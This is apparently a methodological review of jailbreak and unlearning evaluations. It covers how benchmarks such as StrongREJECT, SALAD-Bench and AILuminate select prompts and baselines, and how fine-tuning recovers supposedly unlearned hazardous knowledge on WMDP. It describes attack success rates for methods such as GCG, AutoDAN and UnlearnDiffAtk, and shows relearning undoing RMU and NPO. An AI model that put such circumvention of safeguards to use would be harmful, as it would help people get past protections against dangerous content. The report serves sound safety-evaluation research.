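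So a refusal filter would have helped here. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built one into their benchmark, StrongREJECT. They first removed whole categories from older collections, including lobbying and politics, because models almost always answered those questions. After removing near-duplicates, they dropped any question that was readily answered by any of nine chat models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 70B. They then read the remaining questions and rejected vague or unanswerable ones. Of the 1,311 questions in the seven older collections, only 92 remained. They wrote or generated another 221, for a total of 313.

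Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) made refusal an explicit principle for choosing questions in *GuidedBench*. They selected 200 of 1,823 questions from six datasets and rewrote most of those 200. Every tested model refuses the 180 core questions when there is no attack. The other 20 cover topics such as legal and financial advice, where some companies' models refuse and others don't.

Whether models refuse a question is an imperfect test of whether it is harmful. Models sometimes refuse because of alarming words, so Huang and colleagues avoided questions that become harmful only through a word like "illegally". StrongREJECT's procedure removes a dangerous question from the list if even one of nine models answers it.

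A question that models refuse can also be very similar to a harmless one. *ClearHarm* (Hollinsworth, McKenzie et al., 2025) gives an example from StrongREJECT that asks for a bot to automate hate speech on social media. If an attack drops the word "hate", it becomes a request for an ordinary social media bot, which any developer would allow. The answer would still be useful to someone planning to spread hate, so a judge may well count it as a success. But it is hard to say that the attack defeated a safeguard, because the model has only answered a legitimate question.

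Hollinsworth and colleagues responded by choosing questions for their content. They asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write questions that are useful only for causing harm, so that no change of wording or context would make an answer acceptable. The resulting dataset, ClearHarm, has 179 questions about biological, chemical, nuclear, conventional and cyber weapons. In their internal tests, many jailbreaks that looked very effective on older datasets were much less helpful on this one. ClearHarm is useful for studying catastrophic misuse but much less so for harassment or fraud, where harmful and legitimate requests overlap and most real requests probably have some innocent counterpart.

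### Selecting by the outcome of the attack

Some benchmarks go further and select prompts by how well attacks work on them. *SALAD-Bench* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) did this in both directions, starting from about 21,000 harmful questions.

For the attack-enhanced subset, they sent the plain questions to a range of chat models and kept about 4,000 that the models didn't commonly refuse. They then applied several attacks to these, which produced about 240,000 attacked questions. They sent these to the models and kept the 5,000 (roughly one in 48) that drew unsafe answers from the largest share of models.

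Qwen-72B gave safe answers to 94.4% of the plain questions but only 6.9% of the attack-enhanced ones, and Gemini Pro fell from 88.3% to 20.0%. These figures fairly describe how the models do on a very hard test, but they don't estimate how often an attack works, because Li and colleagues had already discarded the other 235,000 attempts. Even an attack that fails 97% of the time could produce a full list of successes if the tester made enough attempts.

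The choice of models also affected the results. All three sizes of Llama 2 gave safe answers to between 96% and 97% of the plain questions. On the attack-enhanced subset, the 13B and 70B models gave safe answers about 66% of the time, but the 7B model did so only 18% of the time. Li and colleagues warn against relying on the 7B figure because the attack methods targeted that model.

Li and colleagues built the defence-enhanced subset in the opposite way. They took about 2,000 questions that models refused most often, attacked them, and kept the 200 on which the fewest attack methods succeeded. They then added to each question a protective instruction that had worked well on it. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the table compares results on these questions with results on 50 questions from AdvBench, an older and widely used list. The middle column appears to cover the 200 selected questions before the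 protective instruction was added, since its percentages are all multiples of half a point.

| Attack success rate | AdvBench, 50 questions | Selected questions | With protective instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written jailbreaks | 94% | 95% | 89.5% |
| GCG | 94% | 42% | 25.5% |
| GPTFuzzer | 53% | 46.5% | 34% |
| AutoDAN | 32% | 15.5% | 9% |

On AdvBench, GCG ties with the human-written jailbreaks and is far ahead of GPTFuzzer. On the selected questions, GCG's rate is less than half that of the human-written jailbreaks and slightly below GPTFuzzer's. Both columns test the same model. Some of the change may come from the topics of the questions, since AdvBench is a different list, but selecting questions on which attacks fail should also lower the rates. The protective instruction lowers them further, so a reader who compared only the first and last columns would attribute some of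 the effect of selection to the instruction.

A developer could use the attack-enhanced subset to make a defence look necessary, or the defence-enhanced subset to make an attack look weak. Li and colleagues explain how they built both subsets, but a rate from either one can mislead readers if someone quotes it without the selection rule.

### Whose refusals define the set

Adding a permissive model to a test can only shrink the list of questions that every model refuses. Huang and colleagues tested five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. They had planned to include more open models from other developers, but left them out after early experiments showed that those were less safe than Llama. This kept the list broad, but the results don't cover models that refuse less.

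The extra 20 questions in GuidedBench suggest that requiring unanimous refusal lowers attack scores, which measure how much of the required harmful content an answer contains. Huang and colleagues ran each of these questions only on models from companies whose models generally refuse that topic, so the starting point was still a refusal. Seven of the eight attacks nevertheless scored higher on these questions than on the core set. GCG averaged 37.5%, against 9.1% on the core set, and the MultiJail attack averaged 18.8%, against 2.6%. The exact sizes of these gaps are unreliable because there are only four questions per topic. Still, models probably refuse less firmly on topics where companies disagree, and a list restricted to unanimous refusals leaves those topics out.

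Questions that one model handles safely can also draw unsafe answers from its successor. In SALAD-Bench, Llama 2 70B gave unsafe answers to 3.8% of plain questions, and the newer Llama 3 70B gave unsafe answers to 15.6%. Suppose a tester had kept only the 96.2% of questions that Llama 2 handled safely. Even if Llama 3 was unsafe on every question removed, the other 11.8 percentage points must come from the kept questions. Llama 3 would therefore give unsafe answers to at least 12% of the filtered list without any attack.

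An evaluator who trusted the list's name and didn't test the prompts without the attack would credit the attack with answers the model gives anyway. This mistake is easy to make with a published benchmark, because its paper states that models refuse all the questions. That was true of particular versions of particular models. Companies also change their policies, and OpenAI has revised its usage policy several times since Chu and colleagues wrote their questions. A new model may answer a medical question that older models refused, because its developer now thinks answering is right.

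It is harder to notice when a newer model refuses questions that older models answered, because a list built on the older refusals leaves those questions out. StrongREJECT dropped lobbying questions in 2024 for good reason, but its list can't be used to test whether a later model's restrictions on lobbying hold up under attack.

### One common set or one set per defence

Suppose defence A blocks 90 of 100 plain prompts and defence B blocks 50, all of which A also blocks. An attack then succeeds on 10 of the 50 shared prompts against each defence, and on 30 of the 40 that only A had blocked. Prompts that elicited harm without the attack still do so with it.

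| Prompts in the test | Harmful on A | Harmful on B |
|---|---|---|
| Each defence's own safe prompts | 40 of 90 (44%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Prompts that both defences block | 10 of 50 (20%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| All prompts | 50 of 100 (50%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |

B looks better in the first row, the two tie in the second, and A looks better in the third. The P4D results follow the same pattern as the first row, with ESD as A.

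Using only the prompts that both defences block is bound to understate A's advantage, because it removes the 40 prompts that A blocks and B doesn't, even though it makes the denominators match. The problem gets worse with more defences, because the weakest one limits the list for all the others. The full set is the right basis for choosing between A and B, since a user who will face an attacker cares about all the harmful outputs, including those the attacker could have got by asking directly.

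Defence-specific sets are still useful to a developer repairing one system, who wants to know which of its refusals an attack can undo. The first row shows this directly. The sets also work for comparing several attacks on the same model, because the attacks share a denominator. Such comparisons were the main purpose of P4D's evaluation, and the filter suits them reasonably well as long as the random controls stay in the table. Comparing across the columns is a problem because each defence has its own set of prompts.

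The remedy for bad questions in a common set is to read the questions and remove the bad ones for every system, regardless of how any model responds. This addresses the best argument against using the full set, which is that it may contain many bad questions, as with the 160 from Chu and colleagues. ClearHarm, which selects prompts by content, comes closer to this remedy than a refusal filter does, and a tester could apply the same approach to less extreme harms with more human review. The tester can then run the plain prompts on each defence, keep the result for each prompt, and calculate all three rows of the table.

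Reporting how many prompts fail without an attack usually requires no extra tests, since the tester already has to send every plain prompt to every defended model to find out which prompts are safe. Chin and colleagues needed these results for all 854 nudity prompts to pick their ideal ones. If they had published the number of prompts that failed at that stage next to each failure rate, readers could have seen immediately that ESD had the most prompts left.

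## Subtracting the harm that occurs without an attack

A tester who doesn't want to drop any prompts can run all of them with and without the attack, then subtract the harm rate without the attack from the rate with it. In the invented example, the difference is three percentage points (56 harmful outputs from 200 prompts with the attack, against 50 without it). Other ways of comparing the four rates can give a very different impression of the same experiment.

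| Measure | Invented example | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Difference, D1 − D0 | 3 points | How much harm does the attack add? |
| Share of remaining room, (D1 − D0)/(1 − D0) | 4% | How much harm does it add, relative to the prompts that were safe without it? |
| Ratio, D1/D0 | 1.12 | How many times as much harm is there with the attack as without it? |
| Harm prevented, U1 − D1 | 52 points | How much harm under attack does the defence prevent? |
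| Share prevented, 1 − D1/U1 | 65% | What share of the undefended model's harm under attack does the defence prevent? |

The top three measures use only the defended model, so they can't show whether the defence helps. U1 − D1 can, and it equals 52 points. Of these, 35 are harm that the defence prevents on plain prompts (U0 − D0). The other 17 come from reducing the amount that the attack adds from 20 points to 3. A tester who compared only how much the attack adds with and without the defence would miss the 35 points.

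The share of remaining room is about a century old. Walter Sidney Abbott, an entomologist who worked on enforcing the US Insecticide Act, published the formula in 1925 as a way to rate insecticides. Some of the insects in a sprayed plot would have died anyway, so Abbott compared the survivors with those in an unsprayed plot:

share killed by the spray = (survivors without spray − survivors with spray) ÷ survivors without spray.

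If we count harmful outputs as deaths and safe outputs as survivors, the survival rate is 1 − D0 without the attack and 1 − D1 with it. Abbott's formula then gives (D1 − D0)/(1 − D0).

This measure is robust to innocuous questions in the prompt list. Suppose someone adds 100 questions to the invented example that the model always answers, and a careless judge counts every answer as harmful. D0 rises from 25% to 50% and D1 from 28% to 52%. The difference falls from three points to two, because the same six extra outputs now come from 300 prompts. But the share of remaining room stays at 4%, because there are still six extra outputs out of 150 safe prompts. The reverse holds for the ratio and the share prevented, which change in this example but stay the same if someone adds requests that never elicit harm from either model.

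### Pre-ASR and post-ASR

The paper that introduced UnlearnDiffAtk has its own names for these quantities. Zhang and colleagues split the attack success rate into a pre-ASR, which is the rate without an attack, and a post-ASR, which counts the safeguards that the attack got past:

ASR = pre-ASR + post-ASR.

In this report's notation, the pre-ASR is D0, the ASR is D1 and the post-ASR is D1 − D0. Zhang and colleagues measure the attack's effectiveness by post-ASR, but their tables give the other two rates, so readers have to calculate post-ASR themselves.

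One of their experiments tested whether unlearned models could still draw objects they were supposed to have forgotten. The objects are harmless and stand in for content that a developer might want to remove. GPT-4 wrote 50 prompts for each object, and the team checked that ordinary Stable Diffusion could draw the object from them. They then attacked models unlearned with either ESD or Forget-Me-Not (FMN). The last three columns below are calculated from the published rates.

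| | Plain (D0) | Attacked (D1) | Difference | Share of room | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church, ESD | 14% | 60% | 46 points | 53% | 4.3 |
| Church, FMN | 52% | 96% | 44 points | 92% | 1.8 |
| Parachute, ESD | 4% | 54% | 50 points | 52% | 13.5 |
| Parachute, FMN | 46% | 100% | 54 points | 100% | 2.2 |
| Tench (a fish), ESD | 2% | 36% | 34 points | 35% | 18.0 |
| Tench, FMN | 42% | 100% | 58 points | 100% | 2.4 |
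| Garbage truck, ESD | 2% | 24% | 22 points | 22% | 12.0 |
| Garbage truck, FMN | 40% | 98% | 58 points | 97% | 2.5 |

For churches, FMN is far less safe than ESD under attack: it blocks two of the 50 prompts, while ESD blocks 20. Subtracting the baseline makes FMN look very slightly more robust, because the attack adds 44 points against FMN and 46 against ESD. FMN's increase is no bigger only because it had already failed on 26 prompts before the attack, which left 24 to lose. The share of remaining room, which accounts for this, is 53% for ESD and 92% for FMN.

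The difference between 46 and 44 points is also just one prompt. The order reverses with P4D, the paper's other attack, which adds 42 points against ESD and 46 against FMN.

On the other three objects, the difference ranks the methods the same way as D1 does. The ratio reverses D1's ranking on all four. With tenches, the attack multiplies ESD's rate by 18 and FMN's by only 2.4, although under attack FMN draws a tench every time and ESD about a third of the time. The factor of 18 also depends heavily on a single image, because ESD drew a tench from only one of the 50 plain prompts. If it had drawn two, the ratio would be 9, and if it had drawn none, the ratio would be undefined.

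The no-attack rates don't fit the paper's description of the experiment. Zhang and colleagues write that they first confirmed that the unlearned models could not generate the unwanted content from plain prompts. But FMN generated the forgotten objects for 40% to 52% of plain prompts, ESD produced nudity for 20.42% of them in another test, and one method still produced Van Gogh-style images 62% of the time. A reader who trusted the description would assume a baseline of zero and credit the attack with the full 96% success rate for churches on FMN.

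The paper also calls a higher pre-ASR a sign of inherent robustness. This looks like a slip for "lower", since pre-ASR counts failures.

### The Resilience Gap

MLCommons uses the same difference for chat models. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, introduced it in version 0.5 of the consortium's jailbreak benchmark and named it the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = safe rate on plain prompts − safe rate on attacked prompts.

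The safe rates are 1 − D0 and 1 − D1, so the drop between them is again D1 − D0. Goel and colleagues sent 1,200 plain prompts from twelve hazard categories to 39 open-weight text systems, which they don't name. When they applied every attack tactic to every prompt, the safe rate fell from 79.89% to 60.07%, a gap of 19.8 points. The table shows four of the hazard categories. Dividing the gap by the plain safe rate expresses it as a share of the remaining room.

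| Hazard | Safe, plain | Safe, attacked | Resilience Gap | Share of room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 88.90% | 63.19% | 25.71 points | 28.9% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 79.90% | 56.38% | 23.51 points | 29.4% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 73.92% | 58.67% | 15.25 points | 20.6% |
| Sexual content | 59.28% | 52.87% | 6.41 points | 10.8% |
| All twelve hazards | 79.89% | 60.07% | 19.81 points | 24.8% |

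Sexual content is the least safe category both with and without an attack, but it has by far the smallest gap between the two. Hate has the largest gap, although it is the safest category without an attack and the fourth safest with one. A developer who fixed the largest gaps first would therefore start with hate and leave sexual content until last.

Adjusting for the share of answers that were safe without an attack helps less here than it did with the churches, because a measure of added harm leaves out the 41% of answers that were already unsafe. Sexual content still ranks lowest, at 10.8%. Without an attack, 59% of the systems' answers were safe, and the attacks raised the unsafe share by only six percentage points.

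That baseline is also higher than the benchmark's purpose would suggest. MLCommons says testers need a standard set of prompts that models refuse, and that the safety prompts provide it. But the automated judge rated about a fifth of the answers to those prompts as not safe, perhaps some of them by mistake.

Version 0.7 followed in February 2026. MLCommons (2026) presents it as a method for classifying attacks and says it is not a benchmark release, so it has no new gaps to compare. MLCommons does recommend testing every system with both plain and attacked prompts.

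*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, published in October 2026, tests eight named open-weight systems. Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% on plain prompts to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 points. The systems, prompts, attacks and judge all changed from version 0.5, so the smaller gap isn't evidence that models have become safer.

The order of the hazards also changed. Violent crimes now had the largest gap, at 15.11 points, and hate had one of the smallest, at 4.08, even though systems under attack gave unsafe answers to 21.79% of the hate prompts and 16.67% of the violent-crime prompts. The violent-crime gap is large mainly because its baseline was 1.56%. Sexual content had a negative gap, as unsafe answers fell from 20.31% without an attack to 17.67% under attack.

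The baseline predicts most of the variation in these gaps. Across the eleven hazards in version 1.0, the correlation between the unsafe rate on plain prompts and the gap is −0.91. The paper notes that hazards with high baselines have less room to rise, but this can explain very little of the pattern, because even the highest baseline, 20.31%, leaves almost 80 points.

Chance explains some of it. Each hazard has 24 prompts, so eight systems give 192 answers without an attack, and the 1.56% baseline for violent crimes represents three unsafe answers. Any error in the baseline moves the gap by the same amount in the opposite direction. If nine answers had been unsafe instead of three, the violent-crime gap would have been 12 points.

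The choice of prompts also affects the gap between the baseline and the results under attack. The MLCommons team screened about 12,000 prompts on 12 systems and kept those that at least two systems answered unsafely. From these, they shortlisted the prompts that the most systems handled safely, and reviewers picked 24 per hazard. This selection lowers the baseline, so attacks have more room to raise the rate of unsafe answers. A set with more prompts that systems answer unsafely without an attack would have a higher baseline and probably smaller gaps.

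### Net and gross change

An attack can also stop a prompt from eliciting harm. Suppose 40 of 100 plain prompts elicit harm. Under attack, 30 of the other 60 start to elicit harm and 10 of the original 40 stop. D1 is then 60%, and subtracting the 40% baseline gives 20 points. This net change is smaller than the gross gain of 30 points because it also counts the 10 prompts that stopped eliciting harm.

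An attacker who tries both versions of each prompt gets harmful outputs for 70 of the 100 requests, which is more than D0 or D1 alone would suggest.

The share of remaining room is also a net measure. In this example it is 20/60, or 33%, although the attack turned 30 of the 60 safe prompts harmful, or 50%. A tester who attacked only the initially safe prompts would get the 50%. The two figures agree only if the attack turns no harmful results safe. Abbott could ignore this problem because an insecticide doesn't save insects that were about to die. Unlike an entomologist, who can't observe the same insect both sprayed and unsprayed, a tester can send each request with and without the attack and record which results change.

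If a paper publishes only D0 and D1, a reader can still work out limits on the gross gain, which is at least D1 − D0 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of D1 and 1 − D0. For churches, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on between 53% and 70% of the prompts that ESD had handled safely, and on between 92% and 100% of those that FMN had. These ranges don't overlap, so FMN did worse wherever the true values lie. For sexual content in version 0.5, the limits are too wide to be useful, because the attacks could have turned between 11% and 80% of the safe answers unsafe.

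Attacks sometimes turn unsafe answers safe. In Goel and colleagues' breakdown by tactic, all but one tactic made at least one system safer overall. (They describe this the wrong way round, but the changes in safe rate they cite are positive.) A tactic can do this only if it turns some unsafe answers safe. Goel and colleagues say their benchmark measures changes in both directions, but they report only the net changes.

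Spoiled prompts could explain the odd result on sexual content. Suppose, for illustration, that the version 0.5 attacks spoiled 32% of the prompts that had worked as written, whatever the hazard. To produce the published rates, the attacks would also have had to turn about 33% of the safe answers unsafe, both for sexual content and for all twelve hazards combined. Systems would have been as easy to jailbreak on sexual content as on the twelve hazards overall, and the gap for sexual content would be small only because more of its prompts had worked as written and could be spoiled.

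Averaging over tactics causes the same kind of cancellation. If one tactic adds 40 points of harm and another removes 20, the average gap is 10 points, but an attacker who knows this will use the tactic that adds 40.

In version 1.0, three systems had negative gaps overall: Gemma 4 31B Instruct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. They may have failed to understand the disguised prompts, or they may have recognised the disguise and refused. The judge may also have missed harm in answers with an unusual format. The results don't distinguish between these explanations, and only the second would count as robustness. Even then, it would be odd to treat a negative gap as extra safety, because an attacker can send the plain prompt instead.

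When outputs are partly random, gross change overstates how many switches the attack caused, because some would also have occurred if the tester had rerun the plain prompts. Testers can estimate how many by running the plain prompts twice.

Post-ASR could be a gross or a net measure. If a tester automatically counts every prompt that succeeds without an attack as a success and attacks only the rest, post-ASR counts new successes and can't be negative. If the tester attacks every prompt and then subtracts the plain-prompt successes, post-ASR is the net change. The paper's equation fits both procedures, so anyone who reuses it should state which procedure they followed.

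### Judging an attack and judging a defence

Subtraction makes the most sense when a researcher wants to show that an attack works. An attack that did nothing would have an ASR of 52% against FMN's churches, and subtraction correctly reduces this to zero. It also removes the effect of innocuous questions, like many of the 160 discussed earlier, because questions that the model answers with or without the attack add nothing to the difference.

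Subtracting the baseline can also cancel some of the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flags answers as harmful equally often with and without an attack, the subtraction removes most of those errors. But MLCommons found attacked answers harder to judge, so the errors may well differ between the two conditions.

A developer also needs the baseline to decide what to fix. Suppose two models both have a D1 of 28%, but one has a D0 of 25% and the other a D0 of 2%. The first developer should work on getting the model to refuse plain requests. The second model already does that, so its developer should work on defending against the attack.

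Subtraction is a bad way to choose between defences, because an attack can add little harm when a defence already fails without one. A model that complies with every harmful request has a D0 and a D1 of 100%, and so a perfect Resilience Gap of zero. A developer could improve the gap by making a model worse. If someone weakened ESD until it drew churches for 60% of plain prompts, and the rate under attack stayed at 60%, the difference would fall from 46 points to zero. Expressing the difference as a share of the remaining room would not prevent this, because that share would also fall to zero.

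The defence-side measures avoid the problem because they compare D1 with U1. Zhang and colleagues don't report U1 for the object tests, but ordinary Stable Diffusion could generate the objects from the plain prompts, so U1 was probably close to 100%. If so, ESD prevents about 40% of the church pictures under attack and FMN about 4%.

The ultimate score in the MLCommons benchmark is the difference between a system's safe rates with and without an attack. Goel and colleagues also publish both rates, which helps readers avoid the worst mistakes. They base each system's jailbreak grade on its unsafe rate under attack, relative to a reference system. A model that answered every harmful prompt, with or without an attack, would therefore get a bad grade even though its ultimate score would be zero.

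### Random text as a placebo

A tester can subtract the result of a plain prompt or of a placebo. A placebo, such as the random words in the P4D tests, adds words to the prompt, as the attack does, but doesn't optimise them.

Zhang and colleagues tested two random controls on ESD with 142 nudity prompts. One added random text, and the other kept the prompt but changed the random seed. Both had the same 40-step budget as the attacks.

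| | Nudity rate | Compared with plain prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompts | 20.42% | |
| New random seeds | 14.01% | −6.4 points |
| Random text | 57.75% | +37.3 points |
| P4D | 69.71% | +49.3 points |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 76.05% | +55.6 points |

UnlearnDiffAtk's attack success rate is 55.6 points higher than that of plain prompts but only 18.3 points higher than that of random text. About two thirds of its gain over plain prompts therefore occurs without any optimisation. P4D's rate is only 12 points higher than that of random text.

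Random text had a net success rate of about 47% here, much higher than in the P4D paper's own control, where random words made ESD fail on about 14% of the prompts it had handled safely. The prompts differ between the two papers, and the budget of 40 steps may also have raised the rate here. For a fair comparison, a placebo needs as many tries as the attack.

The figure for new seeds isn't comparable with the others. Zhang and colleagues calculated the share of tries that produced nudity for each prompt, then averaged those shares, so a prompt that worked once in 40 tries would count as 1/40. The random-text rate is exactly 82 out of 142, so a prompt seems to count in full there if it works even once. The figure for new seeds might be much higher if it were scored in the same way.

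The seed result still gives a second estimate of D0. The plain prompts produced nudity 20.42% of the time with the dataset's own seeds and 14.01% with new ones. UnlearnDiffAtk therefore adds 55.6 or 62.0 percentage points of harm, depending on which baseline the tester subtracts.

Random text is the right baseline for deciding whether optimisation is worth the computing time, which averages about 26 minutes per prompt for UnlearnDiffAtk, but not for deciding whether ESD is safe. Random text takes no skill, and it produced nudity from 82 of 142 prompts, which is itself strong evidence that ESD is unsafe. A tester who subtracted the random-text result would report an 18-point effect for a model that failed on 108 of the 142 prompts.

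## Choosing a baseline for language models that have unlearned knowledge

When a developer tries to remove knowledge from a language model, the harm rate without an attack is one of several possible baselines. Testers usually measure knowledge by the share of exam questions a model answers correctly, and a model with no knowledge of the subject still gets some right by guessing. It may also pick out the correct answer from the question's wording. If the attack involves further training, the model may learn the material during the attack.

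The usual test is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which Nathaniel Li and colleagues released in 2024. It has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, each with four options. The questions cover fairly harmless knowledge that tends to accompany dangerous knowledge, so accuracy on them is only an indirect measure of harm.

### Correcting for guesses

Suppose a model scores 65% on WMDP before unlearning, 30% after unlearning, and 50% after an attack on the unlearned model. Random guessing would score 25%.

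| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy restored | 50 − 30 | 20 points |
| Share of lost accuracy restored | 20 ÷ 35 | 57% |
| Share of original above-chance accuracy | (50 − 25) ÷ (65 − 25) | 62.5% |
| Share of original accuracy | 50 ÷ 65 | 77% |

The 57% measures the attack's effect, while the 62.5% measures how much knowledge an attacker ends up with. The second figure is higher because it includes the five points above chance that survived unlearning. The 77% is the least useful because a model that knew nothing would still get 38% (25 ÷ 65).

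The chance correction comes from a simple model of test-taking. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4, so

k = (accuracy − 25%) ÷ 75%.

This is Abbott's formula for correcting insecticide tests for natural deaths, applied to guessing instead. It gives the model's knowledge as 53% before unlearning, 7% after unlearning and 33% after the attack. The unrounded value after the attack is again 62.5% of the value before unlearning.

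A model that no longer answers questions properly can also score near 25%, the score expected from blind guessing. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) tested a model unlearned with NPO, a method that trains a model away from unwanted answers. It scored about 26% on WMDP's biology questions however they sampled its answers. When they added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it more than 90% of the time, and without any options it wrote gibberish. The 26% is therefore weak evidence of what the model still knows.

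### Questions that give away their answers

Chance is also too low a baseline if the answer options contain clues. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest option gets 46% on WMDP's biology questions. When they showed three language models the options without the questions, the models scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1%.

O'Brien and colleagues needed a better test because they were trying to keep knowledge out of a model from the start. They filtered documents about dual-use biology out of the training data and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The strong filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist. The weak filter did the same for most of the training, but in the final phase it kept such documents if a classifier rated them safe.

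The "robust set" consists of the 868 questions left after removing the 405 that all three models had answered correctly from the options alone. Three models guessing at random would all be right on only about 20 of the original 1,273 questions.

| Accuracy | All 1,273 questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered training data | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% |
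| Strong filter | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% |
| Weak filter | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% |

The strong filter beats the weak one on the full set but loses to it on the robust set by only seven questions, so the table is poor evidence for either order. The strong filter's row also contains an error, because its scores on the two subsets imply 39.3% overall, not 39.9%.

The choice of questions has a larger effect on how much knowledge seems to remain. On the full set, the filtered models score 15 or 16 points above chance, which looks high for models whose training data was meant to exclude the material. On the robust set, they score 9 or 10 points above chance. The strong filter's apparent effect is also smaller on the robust set, at 8.5 points instead of 12.9. Correcting for chance removes most of that difference. The strong filter eliminates 46% of the above-chance accuracy on the full set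 and 47% on the robust set, while the weak filter eliminates 42% and 51%.

The robust set probably still contains some shortcuts. The published scores imply that the three models would get between 27% and 34% of its questions right from the options alone. But those same models were used to choose which questions to drop, so a new model might do better.

O'Brien and colleagues also ran a version without the answer options, which they call cloze. The tester measures how probable the model finds each answer separately and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. They excluded 197 questions that make no sense without the options, leaving 1,076. The filtered models scored at about chance, so data filtering looks like a complete defence on cloze but only a partial one on multiple choice. The format also changes which defence does better. Circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished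 model's internal processing of harmful text, does slightly better than data filtering on multiple choice and slightly worse on cloze.

A model can score at chance on cloze and still have the knowledge, because the test may be too insensitive to detect it. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) checked 13 measures on models that handle both images and text, including some models that had learned the target facts and others that hadn't. Cloze scores were relatively poor at telling the two groups apart. This may not hold for text-only models, but it is a reason to report both formats.

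### What fine-tuning teaches

Anyone with a model's weights can fine-tune it, or train it further on chosen examples. If the examples contain the answers, even a model that never had the knowledge will improve. Two papers from 2024 tried to rule this out by limiting what a model could learn from the examples.

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) used very few examples, some from the forget set (hazardous texts the model is meant to unlearn) and others from the retain set (general biology it should keep). They tested NPO and RMU. RMU disrupts a model's internal activity when it processes hazardous text.

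| Accuracy on WMDP biology | RMU | NPO |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 64.4% | 64.4% |
| After unlearning | 29.9% | 29.5% |
| Fine-tuned on 5 forget-set examples | 62.4% | 47.4% |
| Fine-tuned on 10 retain-set examples | 61.6% | 52.7% |

Ten examples of general biology can't contain the answers to hundreds of questions about dangerous biology, yet fine-tuning the RMU model on them restored 93% of its original above-chance accuracy. Most of the knowledge must therefore have survived unlearning. The NPO result is harder to interpret. That model scored 52.7%, roughly what other models scored without seeing the questions, so fine-tuning may have partly restored its ability to exploit shortcuts.

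Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, allowed more training but chose facts that reveal nothing about one another. Knowing when Pac-Man came out, for example, doesn't help anyone work out when Juan Carlos I became king of Spain. After unlearning all the facts, they retrained the model on 628 of them and tested it on 157 others. Many WMDP questions draw on the same information, so they kept only 785 of its 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions and called the result WMDP-Deduped.

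Their recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. It was at least 88% for facts that the model had learned in its original training, as long as unlearning had left its other abilities mostly intact. The division controls for anything that retraining teaches both models, but it doesn't correct for chance. If guessing scored 25% and the original model scored 65%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean that the unlearned model had about 80% of the original model's above-chance accuracy.

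The paper also includes a control model that never had the knowledge. Deeb and Roger invented random birthdays and retrained an ordinary model on some of them. Its best accuracy on the others was 31.2%. The model could not have learned those dates before or during retraining, so the six points above the 25% expected from guessing are probably luck. With 157 questions, a score from random guessing typically differs from 25% by about 3.5 points, and picking the best of many training runs pushes it higher. The attack also picks the best of many runs, so 31% is a fairer baseline here than 25%.

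Measured from that zero point, almost none of the knowledge about birthdays came back for two of the three unlearning methods. Their recovery rates were below 35%, but a model that had never seen the birthdays would have a recovery rate of at least 31.2%, because the denominator can't exceed 100%.

In an earlier draft, Deeb and Roger reached the opposite conclusion about the same two methods. Their list of invented people included a few duplicate names with different birthdays, and retraining recovered the information. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, they replaced those names, and the recovery mostly disappeared.

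### Controls in later work

Writing facts that are independent of each other is harder than it seems. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) used TOFU, a popular set of questions about 200 fictitious authors. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of the authors. Its accuracy on questions about other authors rose significantly, although it had never read anything about them. Without this control, a tester would mistake a similar gain in an unlearned model for recovered knowledge.

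Attacks that only change the prompt can have the same problem. Feng and colleagues trained one model on the WMDP biology test until it had memorised the answers, then used it to optimise a short prefix. Adding this prefix to the questions raised the score of a model without that training from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that a prompt can give a model new information. The prefix may instead have led the model to adopt a test-taking habit, such as favouring long answers. Either way, the 14-point gain isn't evidence that unlearning failed, because this model had not undergone unlearning.

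Measured accuracy also depends on how the tester reads off the answer. With an optimised prefix, the RMU model from the Łucki study scored 53.9% when Feng and colleagues took its most probable letter, but only 26.3% when they looked at the answer text. The paper calls this second test open-ended generation in one place and "maximum text generation" in another, so it is unclear whether the model chose among four texts or wrote the answer unaided. A score of 26.3% is about chance in the first case, but would indicate a good deal of knowledge in the second, where chance is close to zero.

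Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, put the control into a formula. They fine-tune the unlearned model and a model that never saw the data on the same material, then calculate

relearning score = gain of the never-taught model ÷ gain of the unlearned model,

with a maximum of 1. A score of 1 means that the unlearned model learns no faster than a newcomer, and a low score suggests that some knowledge was still there. They use the formula to check measures of unlearning, but a tester could use it on an unlearning method too.

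A tester can combine this control with the one from Deeb and Roger by fine-tuning all three models in the same way:

share recovered = (unlearned − never taught) ÷ (original − never taught).

Suppose the attack in the invented WMDP example was fine-tuning, after which the original model still scores 65% and a never-taught model scores 35%. The share recovered is then (50 − 35) ÷ (65 − 35), or 50%, compared with 62.5% when the baseline is chance. If the never-taught model also reached 50%, the attack would provide no evidence about what survived unlearning.

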